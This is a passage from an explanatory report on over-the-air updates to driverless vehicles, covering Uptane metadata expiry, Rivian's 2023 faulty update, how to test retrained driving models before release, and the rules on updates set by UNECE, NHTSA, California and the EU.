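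These reports take up bandwidth and computing time. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), which proposes another way of checking them, argues that Uptane's reports become a bottleneck as the number of ECUs grows. A fleet of 3,000 cars with 100 ECUs each would send 300,000 ECU reports for one complete check. That should be manageable for a taxi operator but would be much more demanding for a carmaker with millions of vehicles.

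A report is also unreliable if the intruder has the ECU's key. After such a theft, Uptane's guidance recommends inspecting the cars and updating them by hand, particularly if they contain partial-verification ECUs. The operator of a driverless fleet can call its cars back to a depot, but a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring theirs to a dealer.

### What an offline car can still do

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on Monday a car receives metadata that expire after 24 hours. It loses its update connection at 8 a.m., and at 9 a.m. the operator withdraws the release the car is running.

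Until 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the car treats its metadata as current and could install the withdrawn release on another ECU if it had already downloaded the file. After that, it won't install anything, but the software already running keeps working. Uptane controls installation but not driving, so the car could still be carrying passengers on the withdrawn release a week later.

A rule of "no dispatch without fresh metadata" closes this gap. Before each trip, the car must have unexpired metadata that match its installed release. In this example, its last trip could begin just before 6 a.m. on Tuesday, 21 hours after the withdrawal. If no trip lasts more than an hour, the car will stop carrying passengers within 22 hours of the withdrawal. The worst case is 25 hours, for a car that received its metadata just before the withdrawal. The rule should apply only at the start of a trip, so that a car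 does not stop in traffic when its metadata expire.

The rule matters most when a taxi can still receive bookings but not updates, either because the update service has failed or because an attacker has blocked only the updates. A taxi that has lost every connection cannot receive bookings anyway.

A shorter expiry time reduces the exposure but makes the fleet more vulnerable to a server failure. If cars renew 24-hour metadata every hour, they have about 23 hours left when the server fails, so a three-hour outage stops no cars. With one-hour metadata, the worst case falls from 25 hours to two, but the same outage would prevent the whole fleet from starting new trips. An attacker could cause this by blocking the server or by taking over the time source and setting the cars' clocks forward. The operator can keep the longer period, send an immediate stop command to cars that are still connected,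 and rely on the dispatch rule for the rest.

### Rivian's wrong certificates

A credential can disable parts of a car without any attacker, as happened with vehicles made by Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker. On 13 November 2023, Rivian began sending owners over-the-air update 2023.42. InsideEVs reported that the installation stalled and left owners with blank infotainment screens. The failure also affected the defroster controls, which made it a safety defect because a driver might not be able to clear the windscreen.

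Wassim Bensaid, Rivian's vice-president of software engineering, blamed a "fat finger" error for the update that disabled infotainment systems. He wrote in a Reddit post, reproduced in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*, that somebody had sent out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. The wrong certificates can disable a system because programs that cannot verify one another may fail to connect, even if each works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) leaves the cause blank, so the explanation rests on Bensaid's account.

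Rivian noticed the problem within two hours and cancelled the update, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. Based on the company's posts, 404 Media first reported that the vehicles would need physical repairs, but it later corrected its headline. Rivian released new software on 15 November and had fixed every affected vehicle by 19 November. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

According to Bensaid, Rivian had beta-tested the software it meant to send, but sent different software. Rivian might have caught the mistake by comparing the hash of the outgoing file with that of the tested one, or by following Uptane's guidance and installing it on a few reserved vehicles first. Signature checks alone would not necessarily have helped, since authorised staff can sign and send the wrong file.

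An operator replacing keys after a theft would be under more pressure than Rivian was, and the new root file would have to reach every car. The operator should still test the file on a few parked cars first, even though the rest of the fleet will accept the stolen keys during the test.

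## How is a retrained model judged before release?

A car's signature checks can confirm that a release is genuine, but not that it drives well. Rivian's staff sent the wrong file, but another developer could send the intended file, correctly signed, and find that the new model drives worse than the old one. Change control should reveal this before release.

Suppose an operator's cars brake for postboxes at dusk because the perception model mistakes them for pedestrians. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so engineers add 20,000 clips of postboxes to the training data and retrain the model. They don't change the network's structure, the training objective or the planner. The new model no longer mistakes postboxes for pedestrians, but the engineers still have to find out what else has changed.

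### Why a small change can spread

In conventional software, an engineer can often correct one rule without touching the others. A neural network uses many of the same weights to recognise postboxes, pedestrians and everything else, so it has no separate rule for postboxes that an engineer could correct.

A toy detector with two weights shows the problem. It gives each object the score

w₁ × outline + w₂ × contrast

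and the car brakes if the score is 1 or more. At first w₁ is 1.0 and w₂ is 0.5. Retraining lowers w₁ to 0.9.

| Object | Outline | Contrast | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postbox at dusk | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05, brakes | 0.96, drives on |
| Pedestrian in clear weather | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35, brakes | 1.26, brakes |
| Pedestrian in rain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05, brakes | 0.97, drives on |

Changing one weight by 10% has fixed the postbox fault, but the car no longer brakes for a pedestrian in the rain. A test on postboxes and on pedestrians in clear weather would have shown the improvement but not the new fault.

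Real networks have millions of weights, but the mechanism is similar. If training minimises half the squared error, one small training step on a postbox clip x₀ changes the output for another scene x by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η × e(x₀) × [g(x) · g(x₀)]

Here η is the learning rate and e(x₀) is the error on the clip. g(x) lists how sensitive the output for scene x is to each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The product is near zero if the two scenes depend on different weights, so the output for x barely changes, but if they share weights, correcting the output for one also changes the output for the other. Nobody can list in advance every scene that shares weights with a postbox, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in driving.

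An improved output can also disrupt software that engineers tuned to the old one. In its filing on school buses, Waymo described cars moving off after a change to the prediction software, which is separate from the planner.

### Tracing the change through the safety case

The proposal should identify the old and new models, the added data, the training settings and the reason for the change. It should also list the behaviours that ought to stay the same, so that testers can check them as well as the intended improvement.

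In impact analysis, engineers trace the changed output through the rest of the system. The prediction software uses the list of pedestrians, the planner uses the predictions, and the onboard checker may use both. The engineers then mark every safety-case claim that the change could affect. A claim that the car yields to pedestrians throughout its operational design domain (ODD) needs new evidence for rain, darkness and crowds, even though the proposal mentions only postboxes. Claims that don't depend on the changed output, such as one about the stopping power of the brakes, need no new evidence.

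This tracing is less useful in a pure end-to-end design such as Wayve's AV2.0, to which Chen and colleagues applied their assurance framework. A single network performs all the driving tasks, so retraining it could affect every claim about how the car drives.

One framework divides the safety case into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars in the field. Each stage has ten parts covering people, tools, methods, materials and working conditions, plus measurements of each. A complete case therefore has at least 150 parts, not counting objections. Reviewing every part for twenty releases a year would take 3,000 reviews, so a developer needs a reliable way to find the parts that a change affects.

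Chen and colleagues list six activities for changes after deployment: impact assessment, regression testing, renewed verification and validation, configuration management, an updated safety case and communication with those concerned. The list follows ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the safety of automated driving. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. The Wayve case study covers three parts of the argument: requirements documents, the qualifications of test staff, and methods used after deployment. For staff qualifications, for example, it calls for the test manager's résumé and a report checking it against set criteria. The case study shows how a developer might organise its evidence, but not whether AV2.0 drives safely.

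Some evidence from the old release remains useful.

| Evidence from the old release | Use for the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Tests of brakes, steering and sensors | Still valid if the hardware and its control software are the same |
| ODD definition and list of hazards | Still useful, after a check for new hazards |
| Test scenarios and recorded drives | Engineers can reuse the tests, but need new results |
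| Checks of the simulator's realism | Still valid for features that both models use in the same way |
| Planner test results | Valid only while the planner's inputs stay within the tested range |
| Miles driven without a given failure | A baseline for comparison, not a record of the new model |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly argues that developers can't presume evidence from one configuration still holds after a material change. The survey suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system when core behaviour changes. With a retrained network, engineers may learn which kind of change they have made only after testing it broadly, so it is safer to treat the change as major until a comparison across the whole ODD suggests otherwise.

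### Replay, simulation and track tests

The least expensive way to compare the old and new models is to replay logged drives through both. Engineers can quickly check thousands of hours of recordings, including every past incident. In the postbox example, they would look for pedestrians that the old model detected and the new one missed, particularly those close to the car's path.

Replay becomes less useful once the new model would have driven differently, because the recording doesn't change to match. If the model would have braked at 3 metres per second squared, the car would have been six metres behind its recorded position after two seconds, and the camera footage from then on was taken from the wrong position.

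In simulation, the model's actions affect what happens next. Engineers can repeat a near miss with a wetter road, a pedestrian who steps out later or a faster car behind. The results depend on how realistically the simulator reproduces sensor data and human behaviour, and a model can pass because the simulation lacked the conditions that would have made it fail.

Track tests run the release on a real car, with dummies in place of pedestrians. They are too slow to cover many scenes, so they are most useful for checking the simulator's predictions and finding timing or hardware problems. Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development environment and the system that will run the model, and to assess how those differences affect safety. A developer that trains a large model on servers and distils it into a smaller one must therefore test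 the smaller model on the vehicle's computer.

### Searching for differences between versions

Engineers often don't know the ideal speed for a scene, so they can't mark every result right or wrong. Differential testing avoids this problem by running two versions of the model through the same scene and comparing the results, but a difference alone doesn't show which version is safer.

Metamorphic testing adds a rule about how behaviour should change between related scenes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears ahead, whatever the ideal speed was beforehand. A programmer can test a sine function in the same way, without knowing any correct values, by checking that it gives the same result for x and x + 2π.

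In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined the two techniques. They retrained InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, on extra data using its official procedure. They then compared the original and retrained versions in the CARLA simulator using 11 rules. Five required the car to slow down for changes such as rain or a pedestrian. The other six required its steering to stay the same after changes such as a different obstacle size.

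The search program CoCoMagic generates scenes and changes to them, then keeps and varies the combinations on which the two versions differ most. The researchers limited each search to 500 simulations and repeated it ten times. Because the simulator's results can vary between runs, they ran promising tests three times and used the median.

One test began with a car crossing a junction in clear weather. The program then added rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The original version slowed and stopped at a safe distance, but the version retrained on more data kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

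CoCoMagic's tests averaged 1.55 on the team's scale for the difference in rule violations, where higher is better, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard evolutionary search. A CoCoMagic search took about 7.4 hours, while each of the others took about nine.

The versions behaved differently in 1,967 (76%) of the 2,573 tests that the team collected from several search methods. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary driving, because the search methods were designed to find differences. Some of the differences favoured the retrained version. If both versions had driven at the pedestrian in the same way, the comparison would have shown no difference, so a developer still needs tests with an absolute pass mark, such as no collision.

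To make the tests more realistic, the team started from scenes in InterFuser's simulated drives and penalised large departures from them. This brought the tests 47% closer to those scenes, but the search found 34% fewer distinct differences, and their average severity fell by 35%. A release team would benefit from running both kinds of search, using the unusual cases to find weaknesses and the realistic ones to judge how much those weaknesses matter.

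The team also used software to summarise the differences in up to 30 readable rules, each describing conditions in which the versions diverged. Four industry practitioners rated the ten most important rules 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in choosing further tests. The panel was small, but such rules could help reviewers who would otherwise face nearly two thousand separate results.

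### Choosing which tests to run

Repeating a full set of simulations for every update may take too long. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), who include General Motors staff, studied how to run the most informative tests first and leave others out. They present a method called CRISP.

Bombarda and colleagues tested two driver-assistance functions by simulating seven types of vehicle in 22 driving scenarios. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the vehicle at least 20 metres behind the one ahead, and lane keeping had to keep it within one metre of the lane's centre. This gave 224 useful tests, and the original software passed them all. They report 59 hours for the complete run, but the times they give for the two functions, about 15 and 9.5 hours, add up to less than 25.

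CRISP records how close the old software came to breaking a requirement in each test. After an update, it runs the tests with the smallest margins first. In the toy detector, the pedestrian in rain scored only 0.05 above the braking threshold, so CRISP would have tested that scene early.

CRISP can also skip tests. If the seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, it tests only the one with the smallest margin. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, for example, the margins differed by just 0.94, so CRISP could test only a pickup truck.

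The team tried this on five deliberately damaging updates. The last column shows how many failures CRISP missed when it skipped the most tests.

| Update | Tests that failed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 15% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 4% |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of steering | 33 of 91 | 18% |
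| Lane keeping plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 68% |
| Weaker signal about the road's curvature | 7 of 91 | 0% |

Skipping tests saved about four hours for each cruise-control update and three for each lane-keeping update. A more cautious setting missed no cruise-control failures. The percentages are also somewhat generous, because the team counted a skipped failure as found if the vehicle representing it failed.

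If one failure is enough to block an update, developers mainly need to find it quickly. CRISP found the first failing test after three tests on average, compared with 5.3 in random order. Another method, which looks for abrupt changes in the old software's signals, took only 1.6. CRISP did better on the standard measure of how early all the failures appear, averaging 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the other method and 0.49 for random order.

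These updates were crude enough to fail between 8% and 36% of the tests, so even the worst result in the table still revealed eight failures. If a subtle defect caused only one test to fail, skipping that test could hide the defect completely. Bombarda and colleagues also found that the method works best when an update preserves the relation between the old margins and the new behaviour. They changed settings by hand rather than retraining a model, and retraining is not guaranteed to preserve this relation. It is therefore reasonable to use old margins to order the tests for a retrained model, but they are a poor basis for skipping any.

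### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new model runs alongside the live system in ordinary traffic. It receives the same sensor data and produces its own outputs, but cannot control the car. The operator records where the two systems' outputs differ.

This tests the model on real roads, in current weather and on the car's own hardware, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. It can also cover many miles quickly. If 4,000 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 600,000 miles daily, so a mistake the new model makes once per 100,000 miles would arise about six times a day.

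If the new model and the live system disagree once a mile, engineers will have 600,000 disagreements to sort every day, most of them trivial. Software can rank them by how close the car was to people, but a ranking program that relies only on the new model's perception may miss the same pedestrians the new model misses, so it should also use the live system's detections.

Silent running shares a weakness with replay, because the new model's choices are never carried out. The new model might repeatedly propose edging into a junction while the old model waits, so engineers never see how the other drivers would have responded. The test also needs spare computing power and could slow the live system if the computer is heavily loaded.

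The results can help engineers decide how much of the old road record to reuse. If the versions chose nearly the same path on 99% of miles, the old record is relevant to those miles. The other 1% needs new evidence, and any new failures are likely to occur mostly there.

### The rule of three and a staged release

Next, the new model controls a few cars in a limited release. If this trial passes without incident, simple arithmetic can show how much that establishes, which is easy to overestimate.

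Suppose a failure occurs at an average rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent. The probability of driving n miles without seeing it is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, set

e^(−rn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

r ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n miles, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

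Suppose the operator gives the new model to 40 vehicles that each drive 150 miles a day, for a total of 6,000 miles a day. If a failure occurs once per 100,000 miles, these vehicles must drive 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

| Vehicles with the new model | Miles per day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the failure | Average failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,000 | 50 | 0.06 |
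| 400 | 60,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 600,000 | 0.5 | 6 |

The failure would have a 43% chance of not appearing in a two-week trial with 40 vehicles. If the operator then updated all 4,000 vehicles, the failure would occur an average of six times a day.

A small trial limits how many more failures occur while staff work out what caused the first. It does not reduce the number of failures needed to reveal the problem, since at least one has to happen before anyone can notice it. If staff take 12 hours to respond, a trial of 40 vehicles will have another 0.03 failures on average in that time, and a trial of 4,000 will have another three.

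An operator can shorten the trial by enlarging it in steps. Running 40 vehicles for ten days and then 400 for five would cover 360,000 miles and give a 97% chance of seeing the failure. The first step is enough to reveal very frequent faults, and the second is better for finding rarer ones.

The calculation assumes that the trial includes the conditions that cause the failure. A trial during the summer holidays may include no stopped school buses, however many miles the cars drive. For a danger like this, n should be the number of encounters. After 300 encounters without an error, the error rate could still be 1%. If the whole fleet met 500 stopped buses in a school day, that would mean up to five errors a day. The calculation also assumes that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the 40 vehicles need 100 days.

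Road trials are even worse at detecting moderate increases in crash rates. If engineers know that the old release has one crash per 100,000 miles, they need about 16.5 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That would take 40 vehicles more than seven years. The full fleet would cover the distance in about four weeks, but the decision to release would have been made long before then. Deaths are rarer still. Showing a rate below one per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death, which would take the full fleet 500 days, far longer than a release normally stays in use.

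### Can a better average justify a worse release?

Before a full release, someone has to decide what test result is good enough. Waymo's stated condition is the absence of unreasonable risk under its safety framework, which is too general for an outsider to tell which test result would have stopped a particular release. Chen and colleagues' work with Wayve is more specific about the types of evidence but doesn't give a pass mark for driving. It is also not an independent check of Wayve, because its authors include a Wayve employee. A criterion would be easier to check if the developer set the tests, thresholds and decision-makers before seeing the results, then gave an outside assessor the failures as well as the passes.

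A new release can lower the total crash rate while raising the rate for one group of road users, so the total alone is not an adequate criterion. Suppose the old release has 1.00 injury crash per million miles, including 0.05 involving cyclists, and the new one has 0.80, including 0.10 involving cyclists. Over four weeks, a fleet driving 600,000 miles a day would have about 3.4 fewer injury crashes in total with the new release, but about 0.8 more involving cyclists.

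The case for releasing a retrained model that does worse in some situations is that delay also leads to injuries, though nobody can identify the people a faster release would have spared. A rule that nothing may get worse would also be unworkable, because it would block nearly every release. If engineers compare 40 kinds of situation, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% even when nothing has deteriorated.

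The first argument against releasing the model is that passengers receive most of the benefit in this example, while cyclists, who did not choose to use the service, face twice the danger. A human driver who hits a cyclist can't excuse it by pointing to fewer crashes elsewhere. The United Nations' standard of a "competent and careful human driver" also seems to apply better to conduct in a particular situation than to an average over millions of miles.

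A new release can have a lower average crash rate than the old one even if it is worse on every type of road. Suppose the old release has 4 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on freeways, and does 90% of its driving in cities. Its overall rate is 3.7. The new release has higher rates in both places, 4.4 and 1.1, but does only 60% of its driving in cities, so its overall rate is about 3.1. The average has fallen by 17% because more of the driving is on freeways, where crashes are less frequent.

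*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that developers should not deploy an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance, since a good total can hide rare but severe failures. That seems the better default. In the cyclist example, the operator could keep the old release on streets with many cyclists, use the new one elsewhere, and correct the fault. A lower total would be a stronger argument for full release if no such restriction were possible and the correction would take months. Developers can deal with false alarms by setting a tolerable margin for each serious hazard in advance and checking any suspicious result with more simulations.

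### What the standards ask for after deployment

Assessment continues after approval, because a rare failure may appear only when the whole fleet is running the model. UL 4600 asks developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the postbox update, one indicator could be the number of pedestrians detected late per 100,000 miles in rain. If that number crossed its limit, the developer would have to reconsider the claim, even if nobody had been hurt.

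The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on safety during operation, which covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, collection of field data, assessment of field risk and countermeasures. It then covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, in that order. A fix for a fault found on the road therefore needs its own assessment. Hawkins adds that developers must include measures during design to reduce the risk from weaknesses that emerge after deployment.

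Monitoring can affect safety indirectly, and ISO gives field monitoring by systems outside the vehicle as an example. If a server in the postbox example discarded reports of late detections, engineers would unknowingly leave a dangerous release in service.

Companies appear to be slow to adopt the specification. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis, reports interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company procedures for meeting it were largely absent. The first round produced only twelve interview transcripts, too few to show how common such procedures are across the industry. The thesis also explains that late checks are costly for learned software because, if a model fails, the developer may need to collect new data, retrain it and repeat the verification.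 A team with a release deadline has a strong incentive to call the change minor instead.

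## What does the law require when driving software changes?

The people who run a developer's change control usually work for the developer, which wants to release the software. The law can involve someone outside the company, either before the cars receive the software or after something has gone wrong.

American law treats a software change very differently depending on what was wrong with the old software. Suppose an operator retrains its planner to judge gaps better when turning across oncoming traffic, while the cars, the streets and the operational design domain (ODD) stay the same. The old planner might have waited too long and annoyed the drivers behind, or it might have sometimes pulled out in front of oncoming cars and caused two collisions. The new file could be identical in both cases.

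### Approval before sale and self-certification

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. A government authority examines the design, usually with the help of a test laboratory, and its approval covers every vehicle built to that design. The manufacturer has to go back to the authority before changing anything the approval depends on.

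The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA can test the vehicle later, investigate defects and order a recall. No federal standard sets how well an automated driving system (ADS) must drive, so a car with conventional controls can meet every standard regardless of which planning software it runs.

An approval requirement delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose a six-week review delays a planner that would prevent 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that drives 600,000 miles a day covers about 25 million miles in that time, so the planner would have prevented about five injury crashes.

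A planner that was worse by the same amount would cause five extra crashes in six weeks, and the extra crashes would continue until somebody noticed. If the old rate was one injury crash per million miles, the fleet would need about 165 million miles, or nine months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An authority's reviewers cannot detect the increase in road data either, because the new planner has no road record. They have to rely largely on the developer's simulations and arguments, but they have the advantage of having less at stake in the release date.

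### Updates under UN Regulation No. 156

The main international rule on updates is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force in January 2021. It applies in the countries that have adopted it and covers cars, lorries, trailers and tractors whose software can be updated. The software company itemis points out that it applies to both over-the-air updates and those installed by cable in a workshop. The regulation also counts a change to configuration parameters as an update, so an engineer who altered only a planner's cost weights would still have to follow the procedure.

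The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years according to slides by the Italian firm Intecs Solutions (2021). The manufacturer normally also needs a similar certificate for cybersecurity under UN Regulation No. 155.

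For each update, the manufacturer has to:

- record the software versions before and after, with data for checking that the files are intact
- find out which other systems depend on the changed one
- identify the vehicles that will receive the update and confirm that it suits their configuration
- assess whether it affects anything covered by an approval, or adds or alters a function
- test it and protect it from tampering
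- keep the records available for the authority.

If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement is meant to prevent failures like Rivian's stalled update of November 2023, which left owners with blank screens. No equivalent rule protected Rivian's American customers in advance.

The regulation also introduced the RXSWIN, a software identification number in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives the example of steering software, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. An inspector can read the number from the car to find the approval status of its steering software. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions the number covers.

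If the manufacturer concludes that retraining the planner does not affect any approval, it records its reasons, keeps the same number and sends the update. If retraining does affect an approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for an extension, or for a new approval if the change is too large for an extension. The authority can request more tests or refuse. The number changes when the authority grants an extension or new approval.

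Two software releases with different planners can carry the same identification number. An inspector can use that number to check a car's legal status, but an accident investigator needs the exact release and its hash. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether a change matters, and for a retrained neural network that judgement is difficult to defend without broad testing.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page from a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a question about the latest version of the regulation. Under the interpretation it sets out, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles needs the number for every approval assessed during the update process, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* covers amendments that would add or align provisions on the number in other regulations, including those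 on braking, steering and lane keeping. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles was still considering these amendments in September 2026.

Countries that accept one another's vehicle approvals do not necessarily accept one another's audits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates when experts raised the question. A manufacturer may therefore have to show the same update procedures to more than one authority.

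### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first worldwide rules on fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use the 1958 agreement, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the 1998 agreement, whose members, including the United States and China, write the requirements into their own law.

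Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in November 2026, although many accounts describe it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of members object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, so the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027.

The global regulation binds manufacturers only after a country adopts it. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA explains that each member is expected to begin a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing. The United States could therefore vote for the regulation and still decline to adopt it.

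Both texts set four main requirements. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the ADS. It must show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. It must also submit a safety case, and it must monitor the vehicles in service and report what it finds.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must meet. This approach suits vehicles that drive in very different places, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety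 case for the retrained planner.

The authority can also run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Guidance proposed by the European Commission, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let it use simulation and choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. For the planner, an authority might add a motorcycle hidden behind a van to the turns the developer had already tested.

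After deployment, the manufacturer must send short-term and periodic reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* notes that the guidance under preparation contains templates for both, and for safety performance indicators. These indicators include near misses as well as crashes.

The Commission presented some evidence on such indicators in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It tested them on an American dataset of human driving containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning that it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Time to collision, which also takes speed into account, scored 0.832. These indicators are useful for choosing recordings to examine, but an ADS keeps different distances from human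 drivers, so a regulator would need new thresholds.

#### Modifications and learning after approval

Regulators still disagree about how much driving software can change before the manufacturer should have to return to the authority. In May 2026 the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for later work. At a meeting on artificial intelligence in October, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, validation and change control. A company with an approved system would then not need re-approval for model updates.

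The Dutch proposal would solve the problem of monthly releases, where a six-week review of one planner would still be under way when the next was ready. But a company with excellent procedures can still train a bad planner, and the authority would learn about it from reports of harm on the road, which is close to the American approach. The proposal would be more convincing if it required the company to publish test thresholds in advance and link every report to a particular release.

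Learning inside the car would be harder to regulate than retraining on a server. UN Regulation No. 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version. A planner that adjusted its own weights while driving would change without any such package, and each car could soon have a different planner under the same identification number. A safety case could then not use test results from one car as direct evidence about the others. When developers retrain on a server and release the result, as Waymo does, there is at least a fixed file to assess.

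Other gaps remain. The group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts do not address, so those texts may offer little help with an event like the one in Austin, where a wrong answer from remote assistance let a correctly stopped car proceed. A British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed a study of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and to reproduce after an accident.

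Britain is also considering whether an ADS supplier could obtain approval separately from the carmaker. This would avoid repeating the whole assessment for each vehicle model, but could leave it unclear which company is legally responsible.

UNECE expects to vote on the guidance document in March 2027 at the earliest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft amendments to the two regulations are due by January 2028 and final versions by January 2029. A fleet that releases software monthly could replace its planner more than twenty times before then.

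### American recall and crash-reporting duties

In the United States, the operator can send the retrained planner to its cars without telling NHTSA if the old planner was merely slow. NHTSA has no power to approve or refuse the update in advance.

If the old planner had a safety defect, the update is a recall. Under Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, the manufacturer must file a defect report within five working days of determining that the defect exists. It must notify owners within 60 days of filing, repair the vehicles free of charge and send NHTSA quarterly progress reports. Tesla decided to recall its rolling-stop function on 20 January 2022, so its report was due by 27 January and the letters to owners by 28 March at the latest.

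The five days run from when the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, not from the first collision. A manufacturer can therefore delay the deadline by not reaching a conclusion, although NHTSA also holds companies responsible for defects they should have recognised. In October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that mitigating a safety defect with an over-the-air update requires a recall filing, just as a workshop repair does.

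If a manufacturer doesn't act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall after giving the company a chance to respond. It can also question a remedy that doesn't seem to have worked, as it did with Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses. But the manufacturer designs the remedy, and the cars may be running it before anyone at the agency has read the manufacturer's report.

A separate federal order requires companies to report crashes, whether or not they suspect a defect. Under the amendment that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report an ADS crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

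These reports could show whether crashes rose after the new planner was deployed. However, a company can ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential, and outsiders then cannot tell which release was running. Reports under the order also do not include miles driven, so an increase in crashes may reflect a larger fleet.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on ADS. It opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and safety monitoring after deployment. Companies would not be legally required to follow the finished guidance, but it could influence what NHTSA asks about in an investigation.

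### California's permits

American states cannot set their own vehicle standards where a federal standard covers the same subject, but they can decide who may operate on their roads. A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars. It also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

A deployment permit describes the ODD, including the area where the cars may drive. An operator would need the DMV's approval before deploying its new planner in another city. The planner in this example stays on the same streets, so the operator would not need an amended permit because of the driving area, however differently the planner drove.

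The state's April 2026 rules allow the DMV to impose targeted operating restrictions, such as limits on fleet size or on the area, speed or weather in which the cars drive. If the retrained planner mishandled turns on fast roads, the department could keep the cars off those roads and leave the rest of the service running. A regulator whose only strong measure is suspending a whole permit may hesitate to use it for a fault that affects one kind of turn.

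The department still has to know what is wrong before it can impose a restriction. Imposing restrictions is not the same as reviewing each release, and limiting where or how fast the vehicles drive would not help if the planner misjudged gaps everywhere.

### European, Chinese and British law

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a manufacturer to obtain approval for the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. Approval does not include the right to run a taxi service, which member states control.

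The manufacturer must tell the authority without delay about changes to the information an approval is based on. The authority then decides whether to amend the documents, extend the approval or require a new one. If the retrained planner changed that information, the authority could refuse the extension. European authorities can also require a recall if an approved vehicle turns out to be dangerous.

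EU law also limits exemptions for driverless vehicles to types with no more than 1,500 registrations in the Union each year. An operator would therefore have to spread the registration of 4,000 cars of one type over three calendar years.

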